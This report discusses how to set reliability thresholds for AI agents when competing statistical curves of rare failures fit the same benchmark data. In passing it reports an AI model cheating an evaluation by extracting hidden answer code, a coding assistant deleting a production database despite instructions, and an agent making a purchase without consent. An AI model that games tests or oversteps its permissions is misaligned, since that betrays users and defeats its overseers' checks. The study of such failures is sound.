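# Setting reliability thresholds for AI deployment when models of rare failure cannot be told apart

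## What a reliability threshold is and why rare failures matter to it

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks such as editing code, querying databases, filling in forms and sending messages. A person can check each piece of an agent's work before it takes effect, or the agent can act unchecked. Before allowing unchecked work, a laboratory, a customer or a regulator has to set a reliability threshold, which is the highest failure rate at which an organisation may use a system at a given level of autonomy.

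The usual evidence may not be enough to tell whether the agent meets the limit. Consider a hypothetical agent that completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, and 80% of those that take about 91 minutes. Two standard statistical curves, a log-logistic and a Weibull, pass through both points. For tasks that take a person one minute, the log-logistic curve gives a failure rate of 0.91% and the Weibull curve gives 1.48%. Suppose the agent may do one-minute tasks unattended only if it fails on fewer than 1.25% of them, a limit that follows from assumed costs of review and of uncaught failures. The agent meets this limit if the log-logistic curve is right but not if the Weibull curve is, and the 50% and 80% results can't show which is right because both curves fit them.

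### Failure rates, autonomy levels and the tail

A failure rate is the share of attempts at a stated kind of task that end in failure, so it depends on what the scorer counts as a failure. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating (METR, 2026). Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. A scorer who checks only the final answer would pass that run, but a customer who wanted the problem solved would call it a failure. A threshold therefore needs a rule for what counts as a failure.

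A reliability threshold also needs a definition of the failures it covers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. Their examples from real use include a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

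The autonomy level is how much a system may do before a human checks it. It ranges from full review, where a person looks at everything, to unattended use. Intermediate levels include spot checks and human approval for irreversible actions only. The threshold for the same agent can differ at each level. If an agent updates a database, a 5% failure rate causes some rework when a reviewer reliably catches the mistakes, but without a reviewer the mistakes go straight into the database.

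An agent reliable enough to be considered for unattended work rarely fails at that work. Its failures lie in the tail, the part of a probability distribution that describes rare outcomes. Most published measurements of AI agents cover the middle of the distribution, where success and failure are both common.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known of those measurements is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*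 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until the autumn of 2026.

The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers look at runs that may have passed by cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the probability of success to the length of the task. In the notation that is handiest here, the curve is

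$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $s$ is the slope. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by $2^{s}$. The 50% horizon is $h$ itself, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%. Nguyen and Fithian give the general definition: if $p(t)$ is the average success rate on tasks of length $t$ drawn from some population of tasks, and it falls steadily as $t$ grows, then the horizon at success rate $q$ is the value of $t$ for which $p(t) = q$. The phrase "some population of tasks" matters, because a different population gives a different horizon.

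The hours in a 10-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, though people often take them to mean that the agent can work alone for 10 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also differ widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. The GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

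A time horizon of X hours does not mean that an agent can take over any task shorter than X, and this is the misreading that bears most directly on thresholds. Writing for METR, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper explicitly rejects it because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, since failures there are costly and hard to spot. Publishing a 99% horizon would be the obvious remedy, but the same contributor thinks that current benchmarks cannot support one. It would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were defective, a perfect agent's measured success rate would level off at 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

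METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. That seems a reasonable guess about growth, but someone setting a threshold needs to know how long the horizon is at the required reliability, which can't be worked out from a shared growth rate alone.

### Current horizons

METR's latest horizons come from the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the post, cites The Information for the figure that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The longest 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The illustrative agent's 10 hours is therefore modest by late 2026 standards. It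 is close to the roughly 12 hours that *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from early in the year.

These numbers are less certain than they look. The November post used an enlarged suite of tasks, and the human times in it are mostly estimates, as Faisal mentions. The suite that METR introduced in January already had this problem, since METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to see how much errors in the human times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors therefore matter less for forecasting the trend than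 for judging what a particular agent can do today.

Benchmark tasks may also differ from the work a model will be used for. The same METR author reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and converted them from a different capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The direction of the gap is still believable, because OpenAI has said, according to Faisal, that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. A failure rate taken from a benchmark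 is a starting point for a threshold decision, but it is probably lower than the rate in actual use.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Even with the right tasks and sound scoring, the failure rate remains uncertain, for reasons that call for different responses.

Chance variation means that the number of failures in a test depends partly on luck. An agent that truly fails 2% of the time will fail 4 times in 200 independent runs on average, but any count from 1 to 8 would be unsurprising. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but more slowly than their number suggests, because repeated runs of one agent at one task tend to end the same way, as the GPT-5 results show. Six runs at each of 200 tasks therefore provide less information than single runs at 1,200 different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian include this correlation between repeated runs in their preferred model.

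Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of a curve's parameters, here $h$ and $s$, once the analyst has chosen the curve's form. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. More and better tasks help reduce this uncertainty too. METR reported that the upper end of that model's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times when it moved to its larger suite in January 2026.

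Structural uncertainty is about which form of model is right in the first place. Confidence intervals like the one for Opus 4.5 leave it out, because METR computes them by refitting the same kind of curve to resampled data. The illustrative agent isolates it. Chance and parameter uncertainty play no part in the example, since its 50% and 80% horizons are exact by assumption. With $t$ in minutes, the two curves give these failure rates:

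$$F_{\text{log-logistic}}(t) = \frac{(t/600)^{0.734}}{1 + (t/600)^{0.734}} \qquad F_{\text{Weibull}}(t) = 1 - e^{-0.693\,(t/600)^{0.6}}$$

The log-logistic curve is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.734. Engineers use the Weibull curve, here with a shape parameter of 0.6, to model the lifetimes of machine parts. For tasks that take a person one hour, the failure rate is 15.6% on the log-logistic curve and 16.0% on the Weibull, a gap that would be hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark. For ten-minute tasks the rates are 4.7% and 5.8%. The Weibull rate is about 1.6 times the log-logistic rate for one-minute tasks and 2.3 times for five-second tasks (0.34% against 0.15%).

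The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, helps explain why the curves separate on short tasks. Applying it here means treating a long task as a series of moments, each with its own risk. This is an interpretation, since a pass-or-fail score doesn't record when a run went wrong. If the hazard were constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes and would fail on 0.12% of one-minute tasks. The illustrative agent's 80% horizon is 91 minutes, so a constant hazard doesn't fit. Both curves that do fit have a hazard that starts high and then falls, which puts much of the risk in the opening moments of a task. They differ in how much, and the data at 91 minutes and 10 hours aren't enough to determine it.

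The log-logistic and the Weibull are both candidate models for this agent, meaning statistical models of failure that remain plausible after someone has examined the data. Real data can sometimes narrow the list (Nguyen and Fithian found that a more flexible curve predicted held-out results better than METR's), but further runs on tasks of an hour or more would do little to distinguish these two. The METR author also warns that the top and bottom of any curve with so few parameters cannot move separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a *shorter* 80% horizon. Results from tasks unrelated to the planned use therefore affect the estimate for easy ones.

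### Why typical performance is a poor guide at scale

An agent that succeeds in 99.9% of its actions fails about a thousand times in a million actions. If a project takes a thousand actions and failures are independent, about 63% of projects will contain at least one failure. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01% would fail about a hundred times in the same million actions, but it would look much the same in a demonstration.

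Industries that run dangerous machines at scale already set very low limits on failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For AI agents, they measure violations of safety constraints, such as destructive operations or leaks of personal data. They keep this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

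Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes giving the same result on repeated runs and coping with reworded instructions. This doesn't contradict METR's expectation about high-reliability horizons, because consistency and average success are different quantities. An agent can fail less often overall and remain just as erratic on the tasks where it still fails. But the finding is a reason not to infer a low failure rate on easy work from a long time horizon.

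Over a million one-minute tasks, the illustrative agent would fail about 9,100 times if the log-logistic curve is right and about 14,800 times if the Weibull curve is right. If the failures are independent, chance would move either count by only a couple of hundred. The 1.25% threshold allows 12,500 failures, so the agent would meet it under the log-logistic curve but not under the Weibull curve.

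## Deriving the threshold from the harm that can be tolerated

The 1.25% limit on the illustrative agent comes from comparing the cost of checking its work with the cost of leaving it unchecked. An organisation can also start from the number of accidents it will accept each year. The two methods often give different limits, and a change in volume or severity can change a limit tenfold.

### Comparing the cost of review with the cost of failure

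Suppose that a review costs $c$ per task and an uncaught failure costs $H$ on average. If the agent fails on a share $p$ of its tasks, unattended use costs $pH$ per task, so it is cheaper than review whenever

$$p < \frac{c}{H}$$

In the illustrative case, $c$ is 1 unit and $H$ is 80, so the threshold is 1/80, or 1.25%. The expected loss per task from unattended use is about 0.73 units if the log-logistic curve is right and 1.18 units if the Weibull curve is right, compared with 1 unit for review.

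The formula holds only if the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer catches only a share $d$ of failures, review prevents less harm and the threshold rises to $c/(dH)$. With a reviewer who misses one failure in five, the threshold becomes 1.56%, and the agent meets it on both curves. A manager who gets this result might do better to improve the review than to rely on the higher threshold.

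$H$ is an average over all the ways the agent can fail, so it depends on how many failures can be undone and how bad the worst ones are. If half of the failures can be reversed with only 10 units of harm each, $H$ falls to 45 and the threshold rises to 2.2%. If one failure in a thousand destroys something worth 80,000 units and the rest are unchanged, $H$ roughly doubles to 160 and the threshold drops to 0.63%. The choice between the two curves affects the decision only when $H$ lies between about 68 and 110 units, so it can be worth studying the harm from failures before trying to settle which curve is right.

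The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula because both costs grow in proportion to it. The formula also treats a thousand small losses as equal to one loss a thousand times as large. That is reasonable if the company can absorb either, but not if the large loss would bankrupt it or if the loss is somebody's life.

### Starting from a risk budget

A risk budget starts from the number of harmful events that an organisation will accept in a year. Call that number $B$, let $N$ be the number of actions the agent takes in a year, and let $q$ be the share of its failures that turn into a harmful event. The agent stays within the budget if

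$$p < \frac{B}{Nq}$$

Suppose the illustrative agent does a million one-minute tasks a year, one failure in a thousand causes a serious loss of data, and its operator will accept ten such losses a year. The threshold is then a failure rate of 1%. The operator should expect about 9 losses a year on the log-logistic curve and 15 on the Weibull, so the agent meets the threshold only on the log-logistic curve. If the operator runs ten million tasks instead, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the agent misses it on both curves, although it is as reliable as before. Backups that rescue nine in ten of the lost databases would cut $q$ to a tenth of its value and so raise the permitted failure rate tenfold.

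| Illustrative case | Threshold | Log-logistic (0.91%) | Weibull (1.48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost route, each failure costs 80 units | 1.25% | meets it | fails |
| Half of failures cost only 10 units | 2.2% | meets it | meets it |
| One failure in 1,000 costs 80,000 units | 0.63% | fails | fails |
| Budget of 10 losses, 1 million tasks | 1% | meets it | fails |
| Budget of 10 losses, 10 million tasks | 0.1% | fails | fails |

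An operator who cares about both money and serious losses should apply whichever limit is stricter.

Someone still has to choose $B$, and established practice offers limited help. IGEM, the British professional body for gas engineers, sets the highest tolerable frequency of an accident at 0.01 per year divided by the number of deaths. An accident that kills 50 people may therefore happen at most once in 5,000 years. The limit on expected deaths per year is the same for accidents of every size, so the rule includes no extra aversion to disasters. IGEM concedes that its curve has "no specific provenance", though the 50-death point matches guidance from Britain's safety regulator. European insurers also plan around a chosen frequency, using a loss with a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in any year.

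Both routes work with averages, which don't show whether failures happen together. If 100 copies of an agent each have a 1% chance of failing at a task, and they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail at once is about 1 in 13 million. If they instead share a flaw that makes them all fail on the same inputs, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all of them fail together. The average number of failures is one in both cases. Copies of one model share their weights and often their instructions, so independence is a poor assumption for AI agents.

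Correlated failures don't change the threshold if a hundred at once do the same damage as a hundred spread over a year. If a hundred at once overwhelm the staff who would have repaired them, $H$ is higher and the threshold should be lower. Correlation also weakens automated checking. An agent that fails 1% of the time, paired with an independent checker that misses 1% of failures, lets through one bad result in 10,000. A checker built on the same model as the agent may miss most of the agent's mistakes.

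### Thresholds in aviation, industrial control and driving

Aviation has the best-known numerical limits. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets lower probability limits for failures with worse effects. The limit on average probability per flight hour is about $10^{-5}$ for a major failure, such as one that significantly reduces safety margins, about $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous failure, and about $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic failure. A catastrophic failure causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

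The last of these limits came out of a risk budget. When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. Checking the total for every aircraft would have been impractical, so they assumed at most 100 ways for a system failure to be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

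$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was assumed for convenience. The FAA keeps the resulting threshold because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service, which justifies it better than the derivation does.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. It allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and it doesn't accept a calculated $10^{-9}$ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also check that failures they treat as independent really are. If a manufacturer can't validate an assumption that the result depends on, the FAA asks for extra conservatism or for proof that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. The choice between the log-logistic and the Weibull is such an assumption, and the illustrative agent's pass at 1.25% depends on which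 is chosen. By the FAA's reasoning, the operator would have to add a margin or gather more evidence. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to quantify flight crews' errors, which suggests that the reviewer's catch rate $d$ may be hard to estimate too.

In industrial control, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61508 sets bands of allowed failure rates for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The standard has four safety integrity levels. According to the software company itemis, a level 1 system that is rarely needed may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, down to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. Systems that work continuously have hourly limits instead, and the level 4 band is $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ failures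 per hour.

The IEC leaves the choice of level to the user's risk analysis. Its draft third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) also sets the lowest failure target allowed for a single system, at $10^{-5}$ per demand or $10^{-9}$ per hour. These limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

The bands apply to hardware that breaks at random. But a software fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and the IEC accepts that nobody can generally put a probability on such faults. It still lets developers claim to have met the target if they have met all the standard's requirements, including those on how they built the system. An AI agent's mistakes look more like software faults than random hardware failures. For instance, METR's GPT-5 agent failed some tasks every time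 it tried them, which random breakdown would not produce.

The draft divides AI software into three classes. It applies unchanged to class I and with extra requirements from a companion specification to class II. For class III, which is AI that existing safety methods can't handle, it covers only the hardware. An agent built on a large language model would probably be in class III. The IEC closed voting on the new edition on 13 November 2026.

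Regulators of automated driving have mostly avoided failure rates. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a draft of the rules relied on a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence, rather than on a single bright-line metric.

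The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes a similar standard, the "careful and competent" driver. This driver is better than average, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. A company seeking authorisation has to satisfy the transport secretary that its vehicle can drive safely and legally, and the draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, without setting a collision rate. The consultation cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. That supports a comparison with ordinary drivers, but the careful and competent driver has no measured crash rate. The same problem would arise for the illustrative agent. METR's time horizons record how long skilled people take over a task, but setting a human standard would require knowing how often careful people get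 it wrong.

### What AI frameworks and laws require

The leading developers' safety frameworks address catastrophic risks, mainly through capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore both bears the burden of proof and judges whether it has met that burden.

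A capability threshold requires more safeguards as a model becomes more capable, whereas a reliability threshold allows an agent more autonomy as it fails less often. A model can be well under OpenAI's High capability threshold and still be much too unreliable to update a database without supervision.

Anthropic has moved from fixed capability levels towards a duty to justify its decisions. The first version of its policy defined capability levels and the mitigations each would require, and committed the company to pause if the mitigations weren't ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was far enough from the capability thresholds or that had the required safeguards. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of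 the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires Anthropic to set out its case in risk reports and provides for external review of them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request such a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which gives the reviewers some independence from the company.

Public rules in Europe and the United States largely build on these company frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk tiers by capability and to justify to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow their own framework, including their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. None of the three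 sets a failure rate. The developer has to make the case for release but, unlike a manufacturer seeking certification for an aircraft, doesn't have to wait for a regulator to accept it.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new document defines systemic risk as a single incident that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

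This definition sets a severity but no frequency, and a risk budget needs both. IGEM's rule could supply the frequency, though IGEM meant it for gas installations. If a developer's agents took a billion actions a year and were allowed at most one 50-death incident in 5,000 years, the limit would be one such incident in five trillion actions. No test could confirm a rate that low. This is a good reason for the frameworks to rely on capability thresholds and safeguards for catastrophic harm, but it doesn't apply to everyday failures, which happen often enough to measure.

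### Measuring more than the failure rate

An operator who counts failures can learn more from them than a single failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar resources. For outcomes, the score on each task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on three runs out of five scores 0.04, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1, because its user at least knows what to expect. Robustness compares accuracy under ordinary conditions with accuracy when tools break, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures. Safety combines how often an agent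 violates a constraint with how severe the violations are:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

The product in this formula is the cost route's $pH$ on a different scale, where severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one.

Predictability could do the most to change a threshold decision. Suppose the illustrative agent could flag the 10% of one-minute tasks it was least sure of, and half of its failures fell among them. If people reviewed only the flagged tasks and caught every failure there, the agent would fail on 0.51% or 0.82% of the unflagged tasks, depending on the curve. Both figures are below 1.25%, so the operator could leave them unattended without knowing which curve was right. It is uncertain whether real agents can do this. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had generally become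 better at distinguishing their successes from their failures in simulated customer service, but not on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models had become worse.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, but they don't propose values. Their own tests were too small to confirm that an agent met a limit as tight as 1.25%. The customer-service benchmark had 26 usable tasks with five runs each, so an agent exactly at the limit would fail fewer than two of the 130 runs on average.

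They also warn that reliability isn't sufficient. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share, and a developer can optimise the scores without fixing the underlying problems. They want the metrics to complement human oversight, sandboxed testing and monitoring, and they see a risk that companies will use good scores to justify deploying too early.

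### Whether to set a number

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that it makes the assumptions explicit. Anyone who disputes the 1.25% limit has to dispute the cost of a review or the cost of a failure, and can recompute the limit with other values. The Concorde budget can be challenged in the same way, because the tenth and the hundred are explicit. A promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" gives a critic much less to challenge. A number also lets an operator withdraw permission when failures exceed it, without first arguing about what acceptable performance means.

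The UK government considered a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Early deployments are too small to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle meets a target. The right benchmark is unclear, because safety differs between types of road and local collision records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

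AI agents add a more basic problem. As Rabanser and colleagues explain, classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, but none of these is settled for agents. A company could accurately report a 1% failure rate on last month's tasks, and that rate could be wrong for next month if the tasks change.

These objections are strongest for rare catastrophes and open-ended work, and much weaker for a narrow job that an agent does thousands of times a day, where the operator can define failures, count them and undo most of them. For such a job, a numerical limit seems clearly better than a general duty to be safe. For catastrophic failures, a number can still help divide up a risk budget, but the case for deployment has to rest mainly on safeguards that work even when the estimate is wrong, like the FAA's ban on catastrophic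 single failures. The illustrative agent's one-minute tasks could be a narrow job of this kind, but its operator has results only at 91 minutes and 10 hours.

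## Checking whether the data can separate the failure models

Without results on one-minute tasks, the operator of the illustrative agent has to rely on a curve, and the choice of curve determines whether the agent meets its threshold. Since 2025, several analysts have tried to tell the candidate curves apart using METR's data, but so far nobody has succeeded.

### Three success curves and their 99% horizons

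Most of these analysts have used the exponential, the Weibull or METR's log-logistic. With $h$ again for the 50% horizon, $t$ for human time and $s$ for the log-logistic's slope, the three curves give these probabilities of success:

$$S_{\text{exp}}(t) = 2^{-t/h} \qquad S_{\text{Weibull}}(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}} \qquad S_{\text{log-logistic}}(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

All three equal 50% at $t = h$. The exponential has a constant hazard rate. The Weibull adds a shape parameter $k$. Its hazard rate falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1, and at $k = 1$ it reduces to the exponential.

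To find the horizon at a success rate $q$, set each curve equal to $q$ and solve for $t$. In the same order, this gives

$$t_q = h\,\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2} \qquad t_q = h\left(\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/k} \qquad t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/s}$$

At $q = 0.99$ the fraction in the first two formulas is 0.0145, so an exponential agent's 99% horizon is always 1/69 of its 50% horizon. The Weibull raises 0.0145 to the power $1/k$, and the log-logistic raises 1/99 to the power $1/s$. For the illustrative agent, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a shape of 0.6 and a slope of 0.734, the results are:

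| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Failure rate at one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 193 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.12% |
| Log-logistic | 91 minutes | 69 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.91% |
| Weibull | 91 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1.48% |

All the curves except the exponential, which does not match the agent's 80% horizon, give the same horizons at 50% and 80% reliability, but their horizons differ by a factor of 2.2 at 99% and 4.4 at 99.9%. On short tasks, the failure rate is close to $(t/h)^{s}$ for the log-logistic and $0.69\,(t/h)^{k}$ for the Weibull. Cutting the permitted failure rate tenfold therefore shortens the log-logistic horizon by a factor of 23 and the Weibull horizon by a factor of 46, so the ratio between the two horizons doubles with each additional nine of reliability.

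### How many tasks would separate the curves

The direct test is to give the agent one-minute tasks and count the failures. Let $p_0$ be the log-logistic's 0.91% and $p_1$ the Weibull's 1.48%. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the log-logistic when it is right, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting it when the Weibull is right. The usual normal approximation for the number of independent tasks is

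$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^{2}$$

which comes to about 2,000. The agent would fail on about 18 of them if the log-logistic is right and 30 if the Weibull is right, and a count of 26 or more would reject the log-logistic. An operator who wants to stop reviewing the work ought to start from the less favourable curve, though, and rejecting the Weibull takes about 2,300 tasks.

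METR's suite has about 230 tasks of varying lengths. Even if all of them took a minute, the expected number of failures would be only 2.1 on one curve and 3.4 on the other.

Rejecting the Weibull would show that the agent meets the 1.25% threshold only if the log-logistic were the sole alternative. An operator who trusts neither curve has to test directly whether the agent's failure rate is below 1.25%. If the true rate is 0.91%, that test needs about 5,800 tasks at the same statistical error rates.

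Longer tasks are of limited help. The test needs about 2,700 tasks at ten minutes and about 50,000 at one hour, where the curves nearly coincide. The curves separate again on very long tasks. At 100 hours the log-logistic gives a 15.6% chance of success and the Weibull 6.3%, so about 75 tasks would be enough. But METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and a result at 100 hours would be evidence about one-minute tasks only if the same formula held over a 6,000-fold range of lengths.

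The 2,000 also have to be different tasks. In a test reported in *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It succeeded every time on 42, never on six, and four times out of five on the other two. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, then $m$ runs on each of $n$ tasks carry as much information about the average failure rate as

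$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. In the GPT-6 Astra test the correlation works out at about 0.93. At that level, eight runs on each of 250 tasks are worth about 270 independent tasks, so the seven extra runs add almost nothing.

Repeats are useful instead for comparing two systems on a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis on 500 coding tasks in which detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs of each task and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on an agent's score on those 500 tasks, but they don't show how the agent would do on new ones.

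### From a constant hazard to a falling one

The exponential was the first serious rival to METR's curve. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, because a task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

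Ord checked this against METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, whereas a constant hazard predicts 0.32. Ord attributed the gap to noise and argued that the constant-hazard curve was the better starting assumption, since it fitted about as well as METR's curve and had one parameter instead of two. Ord also warned that a mixture of people with different constant hazards produces a curve that decays more slowly than an exponential. That warning was about the human results, but the same reasoning applies to tasks.

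In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull, which lets the hazard change during a task. The estimated shape was significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. Mainly because of this regularity, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He gave little weight to the Weibull's better fit, because it includes the constant hazard as a special case (a shape of 1) and so always fits at least as well. For an agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon, lowering the shape from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 8.7 minutes to 31 seconds.

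The comparison with METR's curve, the log-logistic, was much less clear. Hamilton's refit favoured the Weibull for seven AI models and the log-logistic for another seven, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. Yet Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon was 1/20 of the log-logistic's. Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but concluded that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

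The human results give reason to doubt that preference. Hamilton estimated a shape of 0.37 for people. A person with that shape and a 10-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than 0.4 seconds, which is hard to believe of a skilled professional. METR (2026) mentions that the people it timed often failed for irrelevant reasons, which may partly explain the result. Whatever the cause, the fitted Weibull cannot describe people's performance on very short tasks, and it could fail for AI agents in the same way.

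### Why separately fitted curves disagree more

Ord's factor of 20 is much larger than the illustrative agent's 2.2. The illustrative curves have to agree at both 50% and 80%, whereas Hamilton fitted each curve to the full set of results, so the best fits can differ at 80%.

Suppose both fits give a 50% horizon of 10 hours and the Weibull keeps its shape of 0.6, but the log-logistic has a slope of 1.11, an estimate for GPT-5 from METR's older data. The 80% horizon is then 172 minutes under the log-logistic and 91 minutes under the Weibull, a factor of 1.9 apart. The 99% horizons are 9.6 minutes and 31 seconds, a factor of about 18 apart. Moderate differences in the part of the curve that the data cover are enough to produce nearly all of Ord's gap.

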